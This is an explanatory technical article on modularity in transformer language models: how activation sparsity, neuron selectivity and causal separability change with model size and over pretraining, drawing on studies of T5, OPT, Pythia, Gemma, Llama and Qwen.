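# How model size and training progress change modularity in language models

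## What does it mean for a language model to be modular?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers where attention heads alternate with feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. In the loosest sense, a system is modular when it divides into parts that do separate jobs. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has such parts by design. It splits its feed-forward layers into groups of hidden units, called experts, and runs only some of them on each token. A dense model has no built-in division and runs in full on every input, but it still finishes training with some internal division of labour. How that division differs between small and large models,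 and how it forms during training, matters to anyone who wants to remove one unwanted ability from a model without breaking the others.

The vocabulary comes largely from neuroscience, where the standard test for modularity is double dissociation: damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different region does the reverse. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that neural activity uses a lot of energy (the brain takes about 20% of the body's total), so brains benefit from using few neurons per task. They contrast this with language models, whose training objective doesn't penalise the number of active neurons. If modules form in language models anyway, the cause must be the data, the task or the training process. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) shows on a small scale that plain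 feed-forward networks trained on clustered data develop neurons that align with a single cluster. The result resembles a mixture of experts, even though the networks have no cluster labels or routing module.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Most of the evidence on dense models concerns the feed-forward layers. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write such a layer, without its bias terms, as

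$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} \sigma\!\left(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x\right)\, w_i^{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that represents the current token in its context, $d_{ff}$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Neuron $i$ is one hidden unit together with its input weights $w_i^{\text{in}}$ and output weights $w_i^{\text{out}}$. The dot product of $x$ and $w_i^{\text{in}}$ measures how well they match, and $\sigma$ turns it into the neuron's activation. The activation sets how much of $w_i^{\text{out}}$ the neuron adds to the layer's output. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing for that token, even though the model still computes its activation. Many recent models multiply each activation by a second linear function of $x$ (a "gate"), but the layer's output is still a sum over neurons.

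Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret the formula as a lookup in which the input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and the output weights are a value that shifts the next-token prediction. One neuron they describe is active on text that mentions a period of time and ends in "a", and its output favours the word "while". They asked graduate students to label the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, an early hint that neurons and functions don't match one to one. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so a single neuron usually doesn't determine the output.

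There are several reasons to study feed-forward neurons rather than attention heads. Geva and colleagues count $8d^2$ feed-forward parameters per layer against $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the length of $x$, so feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Neurons also far outnumber heads, which allows a finer map. And a neuron is a more natural unit than most directions inside a network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one can rotate a word embedding arbitrarily, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get an identical model, so no single coordinate has a special meaning. Applying an activation function to each neuron separately breaks that symmetry and creates what they call a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and as *Partially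 canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) notes, a privileged axis need not carry a single interpretable feature.

Attention heads are harder to treat as modules. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) reports that heads almost always serve several purposes, and that when researchers disable one head, others can compensate. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) collects evidence that several heads can share one attention function and that one head can take part in several functions.

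Individual neurons are a defensible unit of analysis, but a study that looks only at neurons can miss structure. Many interpretability researchers prefer transcoders, which are wider and sparser networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer, because they think individual neurons mix too many concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) weakens this argument. It examines 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and traces nearly half of the active features in late layers back to individual neurons. The remaining features vary from one training run to the next, but they include interpretable concepts that no single neuron isolates.

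### Four properties under one name

*Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), another survey, uses the word "modularity" broadly, including for the design of whole architectures and for the tendency of some networks to have stronger connection weights within clusters than between them. For dense language models, four properties matter most, and each needs its own measurement.

Activity is sparse when few neurons are active on any one token, and activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive or negligibly active. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, so activation sparsity was 50% to 90%.

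Neurons are clustered by function if those that serve the same function are in the same group more often than expected by chance. The groups must be defined independently of the functions, or the claim is circular. In an MoE model, the architecture defines the groups. For a dense model, Zhang and colleagues used MoEfication, which sorts a trained model's neurons into expert-like groups based on which ones are active together.

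Selectivity is a property of individual neurons. A selective neuron is active on one kind of input and inactive on others. A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

Two abilities are causally separable when disabling the components behind either one impairs that ability and spares the other. Researchers can check the other three properties by watching activations, but testing causal separability requires an intervention, usually ablation, which means disabling or replacing chosen neurons. Han and colleagues, for instance, ranked neurons by attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how much each one contributes to the answer on a task, and then ablated the top-ranked ones to see which tasks got worse.

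A layer can have one of these properties without the others. The table shows four invented versions of an eight-neuron layer in a model with two abilities, arithmetic and French.

| Invented layer | What the neurons do | Sparse? | Clustered? | Selective? | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs | Addition and French verbs activate neurons 1–2, subtraction and French nouns 3–4, and so on | Yes, 6 of 8 idle | No | No | No |
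| Idle specialists | 1–3 respond only to arithmetic and 4–6 only to French, but their output weights are near zero; 7–8 respond to both and produce the answers | No, 5 of 8 active | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Scattered specialists | 1, 2, 5 and 6 do arithmetic; 3, 4, 7 and 8 do French; the architecture groups them as 1–4 and 5–8 | No, 4 of 8 active | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated pairs | In each pair, one neuron carries $a+f$ and the other $a-f$, where $a$ is the arithmetic signal and $f$ the French one | No | No | No | Not by neuron, but by direction |

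The idle specialists would mislead any study that only measures activations. Six of the eight neurons look specialized, but ablating neurons 1–3 changes nothing, and ablating neurons 7–8 destroys both abilities. Rotated pairs mislead in the opposite way, because arithmetic and French are separable even though ablating either neuron of a pair damages both. The average of the two neurons is exactly $a$, so subtracting it from both leaves $f$ and $-f$, which removes arithmetic and keeps French intact.

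Something like the rotated case occurs in trained networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly they could disable one of two unrelated tasks without impairing the other. With the tanh activation function, ablating individual units scored 0.00, ablating directions found by rotating the units scored 0.37, and ablating directions found by a more flexible linear transformation scored 0.47. With the softplus activation function, ablating individual units already scored 0.59.

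They report a similar pattern for syntax and meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one model, a score for how well a "syntax" part of the representation picks out grammatically matched sentences rose from 0.33 with individual coordinates to 0.94 with the flexible transformation. This evidence is weaker than the recurrent-network result because the language test measured which sentences had similar representations, but did not ablate anything to see whether an ability failed. The test also used the model's penultimate-layer representation, averaged over tokens, where no activation function makes individual coordinates special. By Elhage and colleagues' argument, single coordinates ought to do badly there, and we can infer little about feed-forward neurons from the result.

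### Superposition, entanglement and removal

One reason neurons end up polysemantic is superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons by mixing several features in each neuron. Elhage and colleagues produced it on a small scale by training a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The price is interference, because directions that aren't at right angles overlap. (Sparsity here means how rarely a feature occurs in the data, and not how many neurons are idle.)

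The pentagon also shows how superposition can make removing one feature damage the others. Erasing everything along one feature's direction removes about 10% of the squared length of each neighbouring feature, 72° away, and about 65% of that of the two features on the far side, at 144°. The damage is much smaller in higher dimensions because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Whether removal gets easier in a bigger model therefore depends partly on whether the model uses its extra neurons to separate the features a smaller model already has or to represent new ones.

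Superposition alone doesn't determine whether a model is modular. Saha and colleagues distinguish whether features share neurons from whether you can disrupt one computation without affecting another. The rotated pairs above show how features can share neurons even when you can disrupt their computations separately.

An ability is removable if researchers can take it out with little damage to the model's other abilities and it does not return after brief retraining. It is entangled if removing it damages other abilities because they depend on the same parameters. Both are matters of degree, since experimenters choose what counts as "little" damage and "brief" retraining. Removability is a stricter condition than causal separability. An ablation shows what a frozen model does without certain neurons, but the model may hold a spare copy of the ability, or may relearn it in a few steps from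 what remains. Trott describes this kind of redundancy in *How a model got its weights*, where ablating the attention heads that help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word impaired performance without eliminating it, especially in larger models.

Damage to other abilities is also weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems, because a crude method can cause damage that a more precise one would avoid. A network's wiring is also of little help in judging whether abilities are entangled. Béna (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two dense sub-networks with a limited number of links and found that each took on its own function only when the links were extremely few. With even a moderate number, the two became functionally entangled, although the wiring still looked modular.

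### Size and training progress in the Pythia models

Modularity may change as models get larger and as pretraining (the initial training on next-token prediction) goes on. To study these two effects separately, a researcher needs models of several sizes with similar training, and copies of each saved along the way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the work on *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models built for this purpose. The suite has eight sizes of dense model, all trained on the same data in the same order from the Pile, a public collection of English text. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The researchers also trained a second copy of the suite on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

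The table describes the original suite. The neuron counts assume a feed-forward width of four times the model dimension, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes as typical. The last column is the number of training tokens divided by each model's nominal size.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Neurons | Parameters without embeddings | Tokens per parameter |
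|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 48 | 12,288 | 19M | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 144 | 36,864 | 85M | 1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 384 | 98,304 | 302M | 730 |
| 1B | 16 | 128 | 131,072 | 806M | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 384 | 196,608 | 1.2B | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 327,680 | 2.5B | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 524,288 | 6.4B | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 1,440 | 737,280 | 11.3B | 25 |

Size and stage of training are not independent in Pythia, although researchers often treat the suite as a controlled experiment on size. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), for example, credits it with "clean isolation of scale effects". As the last column shows, the smallest model has seen about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back), which make up most of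 the 70M model, and on that measure the figures are roughly 15,900 and 26. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a common rule of thumb that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a computing budget. The 12B model stops close to that point, while the 70M model gets about two hundred times as many tokens per parameter. Training a small model that long is not unusual (Llama 3 8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter). But if neurons become more specialised the longer a model trains relative to its capacity, the smaller models will look more specialised at the final checkpoint, and a reader may attribute that to their size.

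Checkpoints only partly solve this problem. One could compare the finished 12B model with the 70M model when it too had seen 25 tokens per parameter, around step 830, or 0.6% of the way through its run. But Trott found that Pythia models begin to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words at about step 1,000, so the 70M model would barely be able to do this. Models of different sizes cannot be matched on both tokens seen and tokens per parameter. Size and training can also interact in ways that a comparison at a single checkpoint cannot reveal. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on certain tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

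The Pythia models also differ in smaller ways, such as learning rate, which falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the two largest. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes the 1B model from its size comparisons because the Pythia team trained it in a different number format from the others after a spike in its loss, and because it has fewer layers than the next smaller and next larger models.

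Researchers can instead compare models from unrelated families, but then more can change along with size, including data, architecture and length of training. To address this, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) pairs models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and counts Rosetta neurons, whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. A trend that appears in every pairing is unlikely to be a quirk of one training recipe, though size and training may still be confounded within each family, as they are in Pythia. Agreement among Han and colleagues' six models, which have 24 to 123 billion parameters, suggests that a pattern is common in capable models, but a difference between any two could come from size or from anything else their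 developers did differently.

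## Do larger models activate a smaller share of their neurons?

Larger language models usually activate a smaller share of their neurons on each token. The number of active neurons per layer often rises anyway, because layers widen faster than the share falls. Both figures depend on how researchers define an inactive neuron, which is easy in older models but hard in most current ones.

### What counts as inactive?

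In a ReLU model, an inactive neuron's activation is exactly zero, so researchers can measure the inactive share by running the model on some text and dividing the number of zeros by the total number of activations. Most current models instead use GELU or SiLU, smooth functions that resemble ReLU but return small nonzero values where ReLU returns zero. These functions are usually combined with a gate (SwiGLU is the version with SiLU). Counting zeros in such a model would find almost no inactive neurons, even if most neurons added almost nothing to the layer's output.

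One solution is to set a cutoff, as Singh and Sajjad (2025) do in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, where they treat activations between −0.1 and 0.1 as zero. But the size of an activation means little without the output weights that multiply it. In a gated layer, doubling the weights of a neuron's ungated input and halving its output weights leaves the layer's function exactly the same. It also doubles the neuron's activation, which may then cross the cutoff.

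Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, ask instead how many activations one can set to zero before the model gets worse. For each token and layer, they keep the largest activations until these account for a chosen fraction $p$ of the total and zero the rest. In symbols, they apply the mask

$$m_p=\arg\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^n}\|m\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\odot v\|_1\ \ge\ p\,\|v\|_1$$

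where $v$ holds the layer's $n$ activations, $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. Suppose eight neurons have activations 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 20. With $p=0.9$ the kept activations must sum to at least 18, so the rule keeps the first three and zeroes the other five, a sparsity of 62.5%. Szatkowski and colleagues then try a range of values of $p$. The highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy is its critical sparsity.

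This rule also ignores output weights, so it can zero a small activation that has a large effect. The accuracy test partly corrects for that, because removing important neurons hurts accuracy sooner and lowers the critical sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since they use the same $p$ in every layer and a more tailored rule might zero more. Keeping a fixed number of the largest activations gave them nearly the same curves.

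A count of zeros measures how many neurons are idle, while critical sparsity measures how many the model can do without on a particular set of tasks. A ReLU model with 97% zeros is therefore not necessarily sparser than a SwiGLU model with a critical sparsity of 70%. We can only judge the effect of model size by comparing models on the same measure.

### Depth and width in ReLU models

The clearest early evidence comes from T5, a family of Google models that learn to fill in missing stretches of text. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted the neurons whose output was exactly zero in T5 models with ReLU. With random weights, about half of the neurons are active, because the dot products are positive about as often as they are negative. After training, only 2.7% of neurons on average were active in T5-Base, the 220-million-parameter version, and individual layers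 ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

T5's standard models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to activate a smaller share of their neurons. But they differ in both depth and width. The smallest has 12 layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 48 layers of 65,536. Li and colleagues therefore trained variants of a standard T5, changing only the number of layers or only the number of neurons per layer.

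Deeper models were "arguably sparser". Many middle layers of a 32-layer model had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, and no layer of the shallower models went that low. Wider models had more active neurons on each token, but these made up a smaller percentage of the layer.

Later work supports the width result better than the depth result. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) also reports that wider models are sparser, but it found no clear trend in the number of neurons used per token across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers of 16,384 neurons. Among models of similar proportions, *Sparsing Law* (2024) finds that the sparsity a model approaches with enough training depends only weakly on its size. If both papers are right, some of the apparent effect of size comes from the models' proportions.

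Training length could also confound the T5 comparison. By default, Li and colleagues trained their models for the same 100,000 steps, so larger models saw fewer tokens per parameter. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, from 10 billion tokens for 0.5 billion parameters to 40 billion tokens for 2 billion parameters. Its models use gated layers with a ReLU gate, so activations can again be exactly zero. The training objective also includes an L1 penalty proportional to the average size of the activations.

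With the same penalty at each size, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. In T5, the percentage fell but the count rose. The penalty barely changed accuracy on seven tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with it and 49.1% without it, and the smallest scored 40.4% either way.

This finding applies to models trained with a penalty, not to ordinary models. Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had 911 of its 5,632 neurons active per layer, or 16%, against fewer than 30 with it. Cetin and colleagues show that larger models can work with fewer active neurons when training rewards it. Li and colleagues found something similar in T5. They trained versions that kept only the largest activations in each layer. The 3-billion-parameter model lost only about 0.3% in accuracy when at most 128 of its 16,384 neurons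 per layer were active.

Extra width can partly replace active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies small models with a fixed number of active neurons per token. Their validation loss follows a simple formula in which layer width and the number of active neurons contribute almost independently. By the fitted exponents, making the layer about 30% wider could recover the performance lost by halving the number of active neurons. This gives a plausible reason for the share to fall with width. A wider layer has more neurons to choose from, so each token can use neurons that suit it better.

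All these figures are averages over tokens, and individual tokens vary widely. In the penalised 1.5-billion-parameter model, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times as many as the average token. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih" activated the fewest neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. The first few tokens of a text also activated far more neurons than later ones. Two models measured on different text, or on passages of different length, could therefore appear to differ in sparsity for reasons unrelated to size.

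### Critical sparsity in recent models

Szatkowski and colleagues extended the question to current dense models, none of which produce exact zeros. They tested 13 pretrained models from three families (Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5) on nine tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and trivia. They also tested the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. In the table, critical sparsity refers to each neuron's full activation (the product of the gate and the second linear function). The "neurons kept" column multiplies the layer width by the share of activations that remain at critical sparsity.

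| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Neurons kept per layer | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 59% | 4,200 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69% | 4,700 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 44% | 4,600 | 45% |
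| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 8,192 | 50% | 4,100 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4,864 | 47% | 2,600 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8,960 | 50% | 4,400 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 11,008 | 71% | 3,200 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18,944 | 61% | 7,400 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 13,824 | 72% | 3,900 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 27,648 | 66% | 9,500 | 69% |

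Gemma 3, whose depth and width grow most evenly, has the clearest trend. From 1B to 27B, the layers become about three times as wide, critical sparsity rises from 50% to 74%, and the number of neurons that must stay on rises by about 60%. As in T5, the larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, even though the architecture and the measure are different. Llama's critical sparsity also rises, but only from 44% to 52% between 1B and 8B.

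Critical sparsity does not rise steadily with size in the Qwen models. It is 71% at 3B, 61% at 7B, 72% at 14B and 66% at 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that the models' uneven proportions are the cause, since the 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model but is much wider, and the 14B model is narrower than the 7B. They conclude that sparsity tends to increase with size but that one cannot determine it from size alone.

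The instruction-tuned models give another reason for that caution. Instruction tuning doesn't change a model's size or architecture, but it raised the critical sparsity of Gemma 3 27B by ten points and lowered that of Qwen2.5 3B by eleven. It also smoothed out most of the zigzag in the Qwen family, so some of that zigzag may come from the training of the individual models or from measurement noise, rather than from their proportions.

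The trend also depends on which quantity one zeroes. When Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed only the gate values, critical sparsity stayed roughly flat across the three pretrained Llama models, at 27%, 26% and 28%, but rose from 23% to 53% in Gemma.

I trust the direction of the trend more than its exact slope, because the tasks stay the same while the models get better at them. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models tend to tolerate more zeroing on tasks where they score higher, although the relation is loose. A large model may therefore lose less accuracy partly because the questions are easy for it, not because its extra neurons are idle.

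They offer a second kind of evidence that doesn't involve zeroing anything. Take a matrix with one row per token and one column per neuron, and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide these by their sum to get shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ that add up to one. The effective rank is

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k s_k\log s_k\Big)$$

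The effective rank is 100 if the activations vary equally along 100 directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. Szatkowski and colleagues divided the effective rank by the number of columns and found that this ratio fell consistently with model size in the Gemma and Llama models. They interpret this as growing redundancy, which would explain why larger models can lose more of their activations.

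The evidence is suggestive but limited. Because the effective rank is divided by the layer's width, the number of directions in use could be growing even as the ratio falls. The effective rank also can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch, so widening the layer pushes the ratio down automatically unless each batch has many more tokens than the layer has neurons. A low rank doesn't imply that few neurons are active, since a single direction can involve every neuron in the layer. Szatkowski and colleagues themselves found that gate values have about the same effective rank as full activations but much lower critical sparsity.

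### Neurons that are never active

A layer might have a low share of active neurons because each neuron activates on only a few inputs, or because many neurons never activate. The distinction matters for modularity because a neuron that never activates can't contribute to any ability.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran each model on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, code, court documents and medical abstracts, and counted the "dead" neurons, which never activated. Larger models had more of them. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons were dead.

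Dead neurons could considerably inflate the size trend. If a fraction $d$ of the neurons are dead and the rest are active on a fraction $f$ of tokens on average, the overall active share is $(1-d)f$. Suppose the live neurons in a small model and a large model are active on 5% of tokens, but 70% of the large model's neurons are dead. The large model's active share is then 1.5%, less than a third of the small model's, even though its live neurons are no more selective.

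Dead neurons only partly explain why larger OPT models activate a smaller share of their neurons. Voita and colleagues found that the living neurons were also active less often in larger models. The dead neurons were all in the first half of each network. They suggest that early layers mostly handle word-level patterns, which are limited in number, so a large model can reserve neurons for individual patterns and still have some left over. They also point out that a neuron might look dead because it responds to something too rare to appear in 20 million tokens.

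Architecture seems to matter at least as much as size. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises its activations in a different place from the others, had no dead neurons. Li and colleagues also found none in the first layer of T5-Base, using only about 410,000 tokens of text. A neuron is more likely to look dead in a small sample, so this is fairly strong evidence for that layer, and they report similar behaviour in the other layers. They did not report the same check for the larger T5 models, so dead neurons might still contribute to the trend there.

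Singh and Sajjad applied their ±0.1 cutoff to the first, middle and last layers of several models with more recent architectures. In the first layer, 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 22% in Phi-2, which uses GELU. In the middle and last layers of both models, fewer than 1% were dead. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models, which all use SiLU, had almost no dead neurons in any of the three layers.

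That makes dead neurons an unlikely explanation for the rising critical sparsity of the Llama and Qwen models. But the test counts a neuron as alive if its activation leaves the range between −0.1 and 0.1 even once in the whole dataset, so a neuron that is inactive on all but a few tokens still passes. The study also doesn't cover Gemma 3, which shows the clearest size trend.

Dead neurons are a bigger problem when researchers force models to be sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, where eight neurons are active per token, 3.5% were dead in layers 32 times as wide as the baseline unit and 22.9% in layers 64 times as wide. Cetin and colleagues found that over 30% of neurons were dead at the penalty they recommend. This doesn't undermine their comparison across sizes, because they report a fall in the number of active neurons, and dead neurons lower only the percentage.

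### How much do two random sets of active neurons overlap?

Sparsity matters for modularity because it limits how much two abilities are likely to overlap by chance. Suppose a small model has 4,000 neurons in a layer and activates 3% of them on each token, which is 120, while a large model has 16,000 and activates 1.5%, which is 240. The large model activates a lower percentage of its neurons but a higher number, as larger T5 models do.

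Suppose two tokens each activate a random set of neurons. In the small model, each of the first token's 120 active neurons has a 3% chance of also being active on the second token, so the tokens share 120 × 0.03 = 3.6 neurons on average. In the large model, they also share 240 × 0.015 = 3.6. These shared neurons make up 3% of each token's active neurons in the small model but 1.5% in the large one, so ablating every neuron that the first token uses would remove half as large a fraction of the second token's active neurons in the large model.

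In general, if a layer has $N$ neurons and activates a share $s$ of them, two random sets of active neurons have $s^2N$ neurons in common on average, which is a fraction $s$ of either set. This fraction falls whenever $s$ does, but the number of common neurons falls only if $s$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the example, $s$ shrinks at exactly that rate, so the number stays the same.

Current models are much further from having separate sets of neurons than the example suggests. Based on the critical sparsity figures, two random sets of as many neurons as Gemma 3 1B needs would overlap by 50% on average, and two such sets for Gemma 3 27B would overlap by 26%. The true overlap could be lower, because critical sparsity is a lower bound on how many activations a model can lose.

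They could also be higher, because real activity is spread unevenly across neurons. If neuron $i$ is active on a fraction $f_i$ of tokens, two unrelated tokens share $\sum_i f_i^2$ neurons on average, and for a given sparsity this sum is smallest when all the $f_i$ are equal. In the first layer of T5-Base, a few neurons were active on around half of the tokens, and about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth. As an extreme example, suppose 60 of the small model's 4,000 neurons are active on every token and the other 60 active neurons are a random selection from the remaining 3,940. Sparsity is still 97%, but two tokens now share about 61 of their 120 active neurons on average, instead of 3.6.

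Dead neurons have a similar effect. If 70% of the large model's 16,000 neurons were dead, its 240 active neurons would always come from the same 4,800, and two random sets of 240 would share 12 neurons on average, or 5%. The large model would activate half as large a share of its neurons as the small one, but the sets for different tokens would overlap more.

Sparsity lowers the overlap expected by chance, provided that a larger model's extra neurons are actually used. It doesn't show that neurons are grouped by function, and there is good reason to think it can arise when there are no functions to group. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet with every label replaced by a random one. In every layer, fewer than 10% of the neurons were active. They then trained a model on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that no example repeated and there was nothing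 to learn. Up to about 20% of the neurons in the middle layers were active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

They trace this to the first steps of training. Let $z_i$ be the input to neuron $i$'s activation function and $y$ the target output, and suppose the loss is half the squared error. For a neuron with $z_i>0$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j \sigma(z_j)\; w_j^{\text{out}}\!\cdot w_i^{\text{out}}\;-\;y\cdot w_i^{\text{out}}$$

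Before training, the output weights are random, average to zero and are independent of the target. On average, every term is therefore zero except the one where $j=i$, which is $\sigma(z_i)$ times the squared length of $w_i^{\text{out}}$. That term is always positive, so gradient descent reduces $z_i$. A neuron with random output weights adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to lower its activation. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the loss that language models use. The argument requires no structure in the data, but it covers only the start of training, since the weights soon come to depend on the data.

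A very sparse layer may therefore have no division of labour, like the hypothetical layer of shared pairs described earlier. To find out, researchers need to record which neurons are active on which text.

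## How does activation sparsity change during pretraining?

In models with ReLU, activation sparsity rises steeply at the start of pretraining and then slowly approaches a limit. In models with SiLU, it falls slightly. The limit depends little on model size, but larger models need more text to get close to it, so a difference in training progress can look like an effect of size. Sparsity also stabilizes long before the groups of neurons that activate together.

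### Sparsity settles before the groups do

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training*, tracked sparsity while training three transformers: GPT, which predicts the next token, BERT, which fills in masked tokens, and T5. Each had about 100 million parameters and 6,144 ReLU neurons per layer, and trained for about 200,000 steps on 27 gigabytes of text from the Pile. Every 4,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and measured the fraction of activations that were exactly zero on held-out text. This fraction started at about 0.5, as expected with random weights, reached about 0.9 by step 20,000, and then fluctuated around that level. All three models followed this pattern, so it isn't specific to next-token prediction. Because the models were the same size, we can't tell from this experiment whether larger models take longer to become sparse.

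A layer can keep 90% of its neurons idle while changing which ones are active on a given text. To track this, the team grouped each checkpoint's neurons by MoEfication. They then compared the groupings of two checkpoints with the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which looks at pairs of neurons. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that share a group in both checkpoints, $P_1$ and $P_2$ the number that share a group in the first and in the second, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Chance alone would give $E=P_1P_2/N$ pairs that share a group in both, and

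$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T-E}{\tfrac12(P_1+P_2)-E}$$

The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If eight neurons form two groups of four and one neuron from each group switches to the other, then $P_1=P_2=12$, $N=28$, $T=6$ and $E\approx5.1$, so the ARI drops to 0.125.

Early in training, consecutive checkpoints had dissimilar groupings of neurons. After step 50,000, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between them was about 0.9, but checkpoints far apart still had little in common, even late in the run. Slow drift would produce both results. With many groups, the ARI is roughly the square of the share of neurons that stay in their group, so 0.9 means about 5% of neurons changed groups within 4,000 steps. If a different random 5% moved each time, the ARI after 100,000 steps would be about $0.9^{25}$, or 0.07. Some of the movement may come from the clustering algorithm, which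 can return different groups for nearly identical weights. A group can also keep its function while exchanging members, so we can't tell from the ARI when functional experts stabilise.

The researchers used the index to reduce the computation needed for training. They checked it every 3,000 steps and, once it exceeded 0.9, converted the dense model into an MoE model with 32 experts. For each token, the converted model ran and updated only six experts. To avoid recording activity on large amounts of text, the conversion grouped neurons with similar input weights, assuming they tend to be active together. Sparse phases lasted 1.25 times as long as the dense phases before them. In the GPT run, 18,000 dense steps came before the first sparse phase of 22,500, and later sparse phases shrank to 7,500 and then 3,750 steps as the groups became steadier. The dense phases in between let the groups keep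 changing, and the last tenth of training was dense. The method cut the number of computations by a factor of up to 1.44 without making predictions worse, although the GPT run finished only about 10% sooner.

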